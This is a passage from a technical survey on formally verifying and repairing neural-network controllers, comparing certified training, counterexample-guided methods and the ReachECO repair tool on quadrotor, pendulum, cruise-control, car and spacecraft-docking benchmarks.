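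The one-variable system from the first section shows the effect. The next state is x − kx, x starts between 0 and 1, and states below −0.2 are unsafe. On a box from a to b, interval arithmetic gives a − kb as the lower bound on the next state. For the original gain of k = 0.5, the bounds are:

| Boxes | Lower bound in each box | Certified? |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | −0.5 | No |
| [0, 1/2], [1/2, 1] | −0.25, 0 | No |
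| [0, 1/3], [1/3, 2/3], [2/3, 1] | −0.17, 0, 0.17 | Yes |

The controller is the same in all three rows. The error shrinks because a narrower box limits how far the verifier can go in pairing a state with an action that belongs to a different state.

Now suppose the learner also updates k. In each round, it takes one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.05, then halves every box that still fails:

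| Round | Boxes | Gain after the update | Lowest bound after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4375 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.4375 (no update needed) | −0.11 |

Splitting lets the learner keep most of the controller's original speed, whereas without it the gain k would have to fall to 0.2. If the learner had split the boxes until they all passed before making any update, k would have stayed at 0.5.

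A designer therefore has three possible responses to an approximation error:

| Response | In this example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Change the controller | Lower k from 0.5 to 0.2 | The state takes seven steps instead of two to fall from 1 to 1/4 |
| Split the domain | Use three boxes | More boxes to check, especially with many variables |
| Use a tighter bounding method | Simplify x − 0.5x to 0.5x | More computation per box, and rarely exact for a nonlinear system |

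Splitting and tighter bounds don't affect the controller's performance, so they are usually worth trying first. Removing a real violation, however, requires a different controller.

### Training a quadrotor to hover

In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound*, Shi, Hsieh and Zhang (2024) apply this approach to several systems. The largest in their first experiments is a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Its state has six variables: two position coordinates, the tilt angle and the rates at which these three change. The controller has to bring it to a hover.

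A Lyapunov function V, trained together with the controller, proves that the controller brings the quadrotor to the hover. The proof covers the states in a fixed box at which V is below a threshold ρ. From each of these states, V must fall by at least a fixed fraction in one control step, and the next state must be in the box. Every run that starts in one of these states then converges to the hover, so the states form a region of attraction. For the quadrotor, the controller is a small neural network and V is a quadratic function with trainable coefficients. The formula for V makes it positive everywhere except at the hover, so the verifier doesn't have to check that condition.

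The method works as follows:

1. Divide the fixed box into smaller ones (46,336 for the quadrotor).
2. Train the controller and V together on the average shortfall of the bounds, with an added penalty for concrete violations that a gradient search finds inside the boxes.
3. After 100 training steps, start halving the boxes that still fail. For each box, try the split along every variable and keep the one that gives the two halves the lowest total loss.
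4. After training, run the full verifier, which can split the boxes further.

Every box counts equally in the average, whatever its size, so splitting also gives the difficult parts of the state space more weight.

The conditions apply only where V is below ρ, so the learner could satisfy them by making the region of attraction tiny. To discourage this, Shi and colleagues add another penalty when too few randomly sampled states have V below ρ.

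Training ended with about 34 million boxes for the quadrotor, 88% of which passed the bounds used in training. The full verifier then completed the proof. The splits were densest where at least one variable was close to its value at hover. V is small there, which makes the decrease condition harder to prove.

Shi and colleagues also tested two simpler ways of splitting:

| Splitting method | Boxes at the end | Passing boxes, among those not ruled out of the region | Volume where V < ρ | Full proof? |
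|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable that lowers the loss most | 34.1 million | 87% | 54.39 | Yes |
| Longest side of the box | 20.5 million | 56% | 0.0095 | No |
| Fixed grid from the start | 64.9 million | 38% | 0.08 | No |

The fixed grid had almost twice as many boxes as the successful method, so where to split mattered more than the number of boxes. The average loss can also be misleading. In the fixed grid, 99.95% of boxes passed, but most passed only because the region had shrunk so much that the decrease condition no longer applied to them. Shi and colleagues tried penalizing small regions more heavily in these two versions, but training then failed to converge.

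### Comparison with CEGIS

Shi and colleagues compared their quadrotor with one trained by CEGIS, using the same form of controller and Lyapunov function. Verification took 1.1 hours for the CEGIS model and 11.5 minutes for theirs, almost six times as fast. The 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a similar figure, describing a certified-trained quadrotor as 5 times faster to verify. A revised version of Shi and colleagues' paper reports a larger improvement, with verification taking 144 seconds, or 49 seconds when the verifier starts with the boxes left over from training.

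The faster proof also covers more states. In the first version, the region of attraction has a volume of 54.39, compared with 3.29 for the CEGIS model. This is more than 16 times the volume, but in six dimensions that corresponds to being about 60% wider in each direction. The region still fills only about 2% of the fixed box.

Certified training takes much longer than CEGIS on the quadrotor, so faster verification doesn't always save time overall. The revised version gives these times:

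| System | Training: CEGIS / certified | Verification: CEGIS / certified | Total: CEGIS / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 8.4 min / 1.7 min | 33 s / 1.8 s | 8.9 min / 1.7 min |
| Pendulum, angle readings only | 7.3 min / 11.8 min | 94 s / 5.3 s | 8.8 min / 11.9 min |
| Path tracking | 12.4 min / 3.3 min | 39 s / 3.0 s | 13.1 min / 3.4 min |
| Quadrotor | 8.1 min / 1.5 h | 1.1 h / 49 s | 1.24 h / 1.51 h |
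| Quadrotor, lidar readings only | 7.5 min / 2.0 h | 8.9 h / 0.8 h | 9.0 h / 2.8 h |

On the standard quadrotor, certified training took about 20% longer in total. It saved the most time on the lidar version, where another network has to estimate the state from distance readings and verification is much harder. A model that is quick to verify helps more if the designer has to repeat the verification, for instance with different settings.

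The comparison is not independent. Developers of the verifier wrote the tutorial that describes it, and one of them, Huan Zhang, is also an author of the certified-training paper. Shi, Hsieh and Zhang had also co-written the 2024 paper that the CEGIS model comes from, so they are less likely to have misused the older method. A replication by another group would still be stronger evidence.

The two methods differ in initialization as well as loss. The CEGIS model started from a linear quadratic regulator, a classical controller with a small region of attraction, whereas the certified model started from random parameters. Certified training also kept a penalty for concrete counterexamples, so the results support adding verified bounds to training but don't show that bounds can replace counterexamples. They also don't show whether easier verification came with worse control, because verification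 time and the size of the region don't measure how quickly the quadrotor reaches its hover.

The proofs apply to a model of the quadrotor that moves in steps of 0.01 seconds, so they don't cover its motion between steps. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only systems with few variables and that splitting boxes becomes less efficient as the number of variables grows.

### The case for concrete counterexamples

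Shi and colleagues keep the counterexample penalty because networks that satisfy the inequality at individual states are easier to train than networks whose bounds prove it everywhere. The penalty removes most real violations early, and the bounds make the result provable.

The search for violations takes little computation. It uses projected gradient descent, which starts from a state in the box, moves it a short distance in the direction that most reduces g, and brings it back if it leaves the box. Repeating this step a few times from many starting points often finds a violation if one exists. A state with negative g is a real violation, not an artefact of loose bounds. Li and colleagues therefore run this search before computing any bounds, and repeat it inside the smaller boxes during branch and bound.

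Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, rely on this search throughout training and use the verifier only to prove the result afterwards. They train a controller for a pendulum whose motor torque is subject to a disturbance d. The certificate V may rise in one step by at most

γ²|d|² − |e|²,

where e is the pendulum's deviation from its target state and γ is a constant. Summed over a run, this limits how strongly the disturbance can affect the pendulum. The proof also has to show that no disturbance within the permitted range can push the system out of the certified region.

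The loss has three parts. The first penalises violations at random states. Random states can miss a thin region of violations, so the second part penalises the worst violations found by the gradient search. The algorithm stores these in a buffer for reuse. The third part encourages the certified region to grow. When the search finds no violations for a set number of rounds, the algorithm simulates runs from a wider area and enlarges the training box to include the runs that converge.

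A second experiment replaces the disturbance with an uncertain motor, whose torque may differ from the commanded torque by up to 25%. The table gives the certified area in terms of the pendulum's angle and angular velocity:

| Training and verification | Area with a disturbance | Verification (minutes) | Area with an uncertain motor | Verification (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, older method | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
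| Untrained, alpha-beta-CROWN | 8.2 | 9 | 6.0 | 21 |
| Only the certificate trained | 10.8 | 33 | 7.1 | 99 |
| Certificate and controller trained | 12.5 | 26 | 8.1 | 96 |

"Untrained" means before this training, since both networks start from a controller and certificate that an older design method produced.

Junnarkar and colleagues report a certified area up to 78 times as large as the older method's, mostly because of tighter bounds rather than training. The older method replaces each nonlinear part of the system with a loose quadratic inequality. Switching to alpha-beta-CROWN made the certified area 51 times as large for the same controller and certificate. Training then enlarged the area by another 52%.

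Training took only 6 minutes in the first experiment and 19 in the second, but verification took three to five times as long as before. This fits Li and colleagues' claim that models trained on counterexamples can be hard to verify. But the trained certificates also contain a neural network, while the original ones are simple quadratic functions, so the extra time may come from the more complex formula.

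The verifier's loose bounds had little effect on the final area. In the disturbance experiment, the gradient search found no violations in a region of area 13.1, and the verifier certified 12.5 of it. Even if the whole larger region was valid, the verifier's approximation excluded less than 5% of it. Certified training could have reduced the verification time, but it could not have enlarged the certified region much by tightening the bounds.

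### Lengthening the verified horizon

So far, the methods in this section prove a condition on a single step. Verified bounds can also cover many steps of the closed loop, but errors then accumulate and can make the gradient useless.

In the one-variable system with k = 0.5, the interval bound overshoots the safety limit by 0.3 after one step and by 28.6 after ten. The overshoot's slope with respect to k is 1 after one step and 192 after ten. With a learning rate of 0.05, one update based on the ten-step bound would change the gain k from 0.5 to about −9, and the controller would then drive the state rapidly away from zero.

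*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* first trains a controller that the verifier can prove safe for only a few steps, then gradually increases the number of steps. In the one-variable system, lowering k to 0.2 certifies one step. The two-step overshoot is then only 0.2, with a slope of 2, so training can continue with small updates. The verifier's error remains, however, and certifying ten steps with interval arithmetic on a single box still requires a gain of about 0.02.

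The loss combines the reward, safety in simulated runs and the verifier's bounds on the states the system can reach. Including the reward helps keep the controller from becoming more cautious than the proof requires, whereas VEL's later updates include nothing to prevent this. The learner also stores groups of starting states that violated safety or nearly did, and keeps training on them as the horizon grows, because a controller that is safe at step 20 may no longer be safe at step 5. Since each update changes the controller only slightly, the verifier can reuse information from earlier checks.

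The experiments cover two driving tasks and three drone tasks, one of them with moving obstacles. The verified horizons were up to ten times as long as those of five other safe-learning methods, and the controllers had no safety violations in full simulated episodes. The method also trains several controllers for different starting states, so the longer horizons don't come from the gradual schedule alone.

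A finite-horizon proof can be enough when the danger is temporary. If a drone needs 50 steps to get past a group of obstacles, a 50-step proof covers the whole passage, though only at the control steps. The proof assumes that a known neural network describes the drone's motion exactly, so the real drone could still hit an obstacle if that model is inaccurate.

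## Cruise control and a simulated car: repairing the controller without retraining

A gradient update that fixes one failure also changes a neural network's output at many other states, so it can introduce new failures. Kresse and colleagues avoid this with ReachECO, which changes the controller only where the verifier found a problem. It works on controllers that, like Trainify's, take one action in each cell of the state space. The name comes from engineering change orders, the small patches chip designers add to a finished circuit instead of redesigning it.

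### Editing one cell at a time

The controllers in the experiments are networks of small lookup tables. The first layer compares each state variable with a list of thresholds, and the tables receive only the results, so all states in the same cell (the region between adjacent thresholds) get the same action. Gradient descent can train such a network, which then runs as an ordinary digital circuit. A repair adds a second circuit that detects when the state is in an altered cell and adds a stored correction to the output. The correction is zero in every other cell, so the controller's actions there don't change.

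The verifier follows BBReach, a tool from *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022). It encloses the next states in a box, as described in the first section, and cuts the box along the cell boundaries so that every piece has a single action. Trainify's model instead rounds the box up to whole cells, which caused a spurious failure in the one-variable example with four cells. Keeping the cut pieces avoids that failure because no piece extends below −0.125, so the verifier can prove the same controller safe without splitting any cells.

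Each step must pass two tests. The enclosure of all motion during the step must avoid the unsafe set, so violations between readings count as failures. The box of next states must also avoid the known part of the losing set, the set of states from which no permitted sequence of actions can keep the system safe. At first, the known part may be just the unsafe set.

### Searching for an earlier intervention

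In the cruise-control task, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. The state consists of the gap p between them and the relative velocity v, which is negative when the gap is closing. Every 0.1 seconds, the controller chooses a relative acceleration a between −100 and 100 metres per second squared, where positive values mean braking. Over one step,

p⁺ = p + 0.1v + 0.005a and v⁺ = v + 0.1a.

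The strongest braking is about ten times what an ordinary car can manage.

Suppose the gap is 11 metres and closing at 40 metres per second, and the controller never brakes. The table shows the gap in metres if full braking begins at different points:

| Gap when braking begins | Start | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.3 s | 0.4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never brakes | 11 | 7 | 3 | −1 | – |
| 3 m | 11 | 7 | 3 | −0.5 | – |
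| 7 m | 11 | 7 | 3.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 11 m | 11 | 7.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 3 |

The verifier finds the collision in the step that begins at 3 metres. If full braking is the only alternative action, and each state in the table lies in its own cell, the repair goes as follows:

1. At 3 metres, the search needs one safe step. Even full braking leads to a collision, so it is too late to intervene there.
2. The search moves back to 7 metres, where it now needs two safe steps. Full braking provides them, so ReachECO changes the controller and resumes verification.
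3. Verification now fails in the step that begins at 1 metre. The search moves back through 3.5 and 7 metres without success. At 11 metres, it finds the four safe steps it needs.

The repaired car stops closing the gap at 3 metres. It never reaches the state at 7 metres, so ReachECO drops its change to the controller there.

With several possible actions and many boxes, the search becomes a game. ReachECO must find a safe action a₀ for the failing box B₀, then a safe action a₁ for each box B₁ that can follow, and so on for the required h steps. If the search fails, ReachECO moves back to the box that B₀ came from and requires h + 1 safe steps.

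ReachECO also extends the known losing set to avoid repeating failed searches. If every permitted action from a box leads into that set, ReachECO adds the box to it. In the example, it adds the state at 3 metres first.

For this task, the exact boundary is known. A closing car can avoid a collision only if p is greater than v²/200, which is 8 metres at 40 metres per second. A verifier with this formula would immediately reject the step from 11 to 7 metres, and the search would need to look only one step ahead.

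### Removing some artefacts first

ReachECO checks for two kinds of approximation error before it changes the controller.

The first comes from merging. To limit the number of boxes, the verifier replaces all the boxes in a cell with one larger box that encloses them. A failure in the larger box may involve states that none of the original boxes contained. ReachECO therefore repeats the previous step without merging. If the failure disappears, it leaves the controller unchanged and turns off merging for that cell at that time step.

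The second comes from the enclosure of the motion between readings. ReachECO first divides each control step into 10 time segments. If a segment touches the unsafe set, ReachECO repeats the check with 100 segments and accepts the failure only if it recurs.

Both checks refine the proof while keeping the controller fixed, as CEGAR does. They don't remove the error from enclosing each set of next states in a box, so some of the failures that ReachECO repairs may still be spurious.

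### Reconciling repairs

Separate failures can require different actions in the same cell. Suppose one group of runs enters a cell from the left and can safely steer left or go straight, while another enters from the right and can safely steer right or go straight. Going straight works for both groups, but if the first had to steer left and the second had to steer right, no single action would work.

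ReachECO passes all the safe options from each search to a constraint solver. The solver must choose one action per cell so that every failing box gets a safe continuation. If several choices work, it looks for one close to the original controller, and after 60 seconds it accepts the best it has found.

If no choice works, ReachECO moves some of the conflicting repairs back a step. In the example, it could change the first group's earlier steering so that those runs never enter the disputed cell. Repairs at the starting states can't move further back, so they take priority, and ReachECO may discard older repairs that conflict with them. It returns "unknown" if the repairs at the starting states conflict with each other, or if one of them has no safe continuation.

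### What the theorems assume

Kresse and colleagues prove three results about this procedure.

ReachECO is sound, meaning that if it returns a controller, no run from the starting set enters the unsafe set within the verified horizon. The proof requires that the enclosures contain every real motion and that, after each change, ReachECO recheck every step the change could affect. In tasks with a goal, the guarantee covers a run only until it safely reaches the goal.

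ReachECO is guaranteed to stop, with either a controller or "unknown", if the horizon is finite and the solver finds a consistent set of repairs whenever one exists. Each repair adds a requirement that the current controller violates. With n cells and m alternative actions per cell, there are at most (m + 1)ⁿ possible controllers, and the rules for discarding repairs prevent the search from cycling. Loops that retrain by gradient descent have no comparable guarantee, as explained in the path-tracking section. But even 100 cells with one alternative action each allow about 10³⁰ controllers, so ReachECO may not stop within a practical time.

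By the completeness theorem, ReachECO finds a controller that passes the verifier if the search tries every action and a passing controller already exists on the same cells. That existing controller must pass the same verifier and stay out of the losing set that ReachECO has built up by the end. A second version of the theorem lets the search try fewer actions, as long as they include those that the existing controller would take.

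An answer of "unknown" therefore doesn't show that the task is impossible. Finding a safe controller might require smaller cells, tighter enclosures or an action the search never tried.

### Cruise-control results

Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers with different random seeds. Before repair, the controllers collided in between 12% and 33% of their simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five. Each repaired controller is proven to avoid collisions indefinitely from about 96% of the starting states where the gap is under 100 metres and closing but a collision is still avoidable. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 because avoiding the large collision penalty gained much more reward than the extra braking lost.

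They compared ReachECO with four other approaches:

- Two fine-tuning loops retrain on the states where verification fails, with full braking as the correct action, and on 100,000 safe examples of the controller's original behaviour. One uses BBReach. The other uses NCubeV, a verifier for standard ReLU networks.
- REASSURE adds small patch networks to a ReLU network in the regions where NCubeV finds failures.
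- STLGym continues reinforcement learning with a reward derived from the specification. It comes from Hamilton, Robinette and Johnson (2022), in *Training Agents to Satisfy Timed and Untimed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*.

| Method | Controller | Losing set given? | Time (seconds) | States with a changed action | Average change | Proved safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Lookup tables | Yes | 2 | 8.2% | 0.036 | Yes |
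| Fine-tuning with BBReach | Lookup tables | Yes | 25 | 96.9% | 0.324 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning with NCubeV | ReLU network | Yes | 1,760 | 47.8% | 0.036 | Yes |
| REASSURE | ReLU network | Yes | 88 | 1.2% | 0.003 | Not checked |
| ReachECO, full braking only | Lookup tables | No | 19 | 12.6% | 0.057 | Yes |
| STLGym | ReLU network | No | 47 | 41.4% | 0.151 | No |

The times for REASSURE and STLGym exclude verification. The changes are on a scale where the controller's output runs from −1 to 1.

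The percentages are shares of states, not cells. ReachECO changed an average of 91 cells when it had the losing set and 153 when it didn't. The grid has 82 intervals for each of the two variables, or 6,724 cells, so these averages are about 1% and 2% of the cells. The share of states is higher, probably because much of the grid lies outside the starting region.

The fairest comparison is with the BBReach loop, which repaired the same kind of controller with the same knowledge of the losing set. The loop took about twelve times as long and changed the average output nine times as much. The 96.9% figure is weaker evidence because it counts any change above one millionth. The comparison covers only one fine-tuning setup, and a lower learning rate or more examples of the original behaviour might have preserved more of that behaviour.

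Fine-tuning the ReLU network changed its output by the same average amount as ReachECO, but spread the change over many more states. REASSURE made the smallest changes, partly because its network was safer before the repair, with collisions in 12.7% of runs. But NCubeV doesn't support networks with REASSURE's patches, so there is no proof that the repair worked.

### Further reinforcement learning

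STLGym had no access to the losing set. Its reward at each step was the smallest gap recorded so far, divided by 100. Kresse and colleagues ran it five times, starting from the same ReLU controller and training for 200,000 steps, the same number as in the original training. They tested each run at ten points during training, starting the car just inside the region where a collision is avoidable. Every test included collisions, and in some runs the reward also fell substantially.

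These starting states are very demanding, since a car closing at 40 metres per second from 8.1 metres away must average nearly 99% of full braking until it matches the other car's speed. The reward may also have distinguished too weakly between a near miss and a slight collision. A gap of 0.1 metres earns 0.001 per step and an overlap of 0.1 metres earns −0.001, while staying 50 metres away earns 0.5. Training could therefore improve the total reward much more by keeping large gaps large than by preventing narrow collisions.

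The comparison with ReachECO is uneven because the two methods started from different kinds of controllers. ReachECO also received a useful hint, since full braking was the only action it could try. Kresse and colleagues had to restrict it this way because some searches needed at least 11 steps. With 11 possible actions, 11 steps allow up to 285 billion sequences, before counting the boxes each action can lead to.

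A smaller test, with starting gaps below 30 metres, shows how much prior knowledge matters:

| Information given to ReachECO | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Unsafe set only, without extending the losing set | 163 |
| Unsafe set only, extending the losing set during the search | 29 |
| Part of the losing set, computed in advance | 11 |
| Unsafe set only, extending the losing set and trying only full braking | 5 |
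| Exact losing set | 3 |

ReachECO can therefore work from the unsafe set alone, but only on small problems unless the designer knows which actions are likely to help.

### The undecided failures in Car2D

In the Car2D task, a car must drive around two rectangular obstacles to reach a goal. Its state is its two position coordinates, its heading and its speed. It starts anywhere in a one-metre square at just under 1 metre per second, and the controller sets its acceleration and turn rate once a second.

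The original controller had no violations in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier reported a possible violation at the third time step. ReachECO tried to repair the controller by changing only the steering. Most of its searches needed to look one step ahead, but 88 needed two steps and 7 needed three. After 42 seconds, it had changed 39 cells, and the new controller passed verification.

Kresse and colleagues offer two explanations. The verifier may have found rare failures that the simulations missed, or its approximation may have included collisions that can't happen. Several of the repaired regions were almost never visited in the simulations, which fits both explanations.

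The 1,000 safe runs rule out frequent failures but not rare ones. If a controller fails with probability p, it passes 1,000 independent runs with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below that. The bound applies to the average failure rate over the sampled starting states, so a small group of them could still fail every time. For example, a region 18% as wide as the starting set in each of the four variables makes up about 0.1% of its volume. Even if every run from that region failed, 1,000 random runs would miss it about 37% of the time.

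A third explanation is that the car collides between readings. At 1 metre per second, it can cut across the corner of an obstacle at 45° and be 0.35 metres inside it halfway between two safe readings. The verifier checks this motion, but Kresse and colleagues don't say whether their simulations did. If the simulations recorded only one position per second, they could have missed such collisions, as with the braking cart.

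### How to decide

A researcher could settle the question with the same two-part check used for the battery controllers, first running simulations and then retrying the proof for the unchanged controller on smaller regions. ReachECO already records which boxes led to each failing box, so the researcher could focus both parts on the starting states that led to the failure. The simulations would need many readings per control step to catch collisions that happen between the controller's own readings.

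Existing tools contain most of what this requires. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four verifiers that took part in an annual competition for systems with neural controllers. CROWN-Reach combines a falsifier with a search that splits the starting states. CORA begins with random simulations. If one violates the specification, CORA confirms the violation by computing the reachable set for that run, because numerical errors in a simulation could produce a false violation. JuliaReach also uses sets to validate its simulated failures.

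Both parts of the check could still end without an answer, for instance if the real failures are extremely rare and the verifier runs out of time before its boxes are small enough. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, developed a method that can settle such cases for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. It rounds the aircraft's state to a grid before each use of the neural network, then works backwards from possible collisions:

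1. Divide all the collision states into small sets.
2. For each set, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each possible turn command.
3. Keep only the earlier states in which the network would give that command.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the search reaches a state where an encounter can begin.

If no search reaches such a state, the rounded system is safe. Otherwise, Bak and Tran make the grid finer and try again. They prove that this process eventually either shows the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original one. For the networks they tested, they found collisions in the original system, even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight.

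The same approach might work for Car2D. Its controller already takes one action per cell, so rounding the state would be unnecessary. Bak and Tran can compute earlier states exactly because the aircraft's motion is linear under a fixed command. The car's motion also becomes linear under a fixed command if the state includes its two velocity components and the sine and cosine of its heading. The search would still have to enclose the nonlinear relations between these variables. It would also have to cover the motion between readings, since Bak and Tran check for collisions only once a second.

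The repaired controller is safe in the model whichever explanation is right. If the failures were real, 1,000 random runs were an inadequate test of this controller, but if they were spurious, ReachECO changed correct behaviour only to make verification succeed. Kresse and colleagues don't report the car's reward after the repair, so the effect of those changes on its performance is unknown.

### Docking from further away

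ReachECO also certified three controllers for the spacecraft docking task, two of which needed repairs. The earlier certificates covered starting positions within 11 metres of the target along each axis, but here both coordinates start between 70 and 120 metres. The proof spans more than 850 control steps, the number needed for every set of states to reach the goal. Unlike the earlier proof, it also shows that the speed limit holds between readings.

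| Controller | Safe simulated runs before repair | Cells changed | Lookup tables added | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 75.9% | 3,309 | About 6,400 | 1.09 |

The same question arises for the first controller as for Car2D, because this controller had no failures in simulation but needed five changes to pass. The third controller had real failures, and its average reward rose slightly after the repair.

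The repair to the third controller affected less than 0.001% of the grid's 689 million cells, but its patch needs almost as much hardware as the original circuit, which uses about 6,900 lookup tables. Without the reachability analysis, the patch would have had to correct every cell from which one step could break the speed limit, which Kresse and colleagues estimate would take at least 120,000 lookup tables.

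The search again relied on prior knowledge, taking its alternative actions from a simple backup controller that steers towards the target at 0.15 metres per second. Nearly all the searches needed only one step of lookahead, and 21 needed two.

All three benchmarks have only two or four state variables, and the grid grows as quickly with extra variables as it does in Trainify. ReachECO examines only the cells that its boxes reach, but that number could also grow quickly. Kresse and colleagues wrote separate enclosure formulas for each task, so a new system needs new formulas. Their formulas are also fairly coarse, and tighter ones might avoid some unnecessary repairs.

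The method also depends on the controller taking a single action in each cell. A designer could add a similar table of corrections to an ordinary neural network, but the verifier would then have to bound the network's output within each unrepaired cell.
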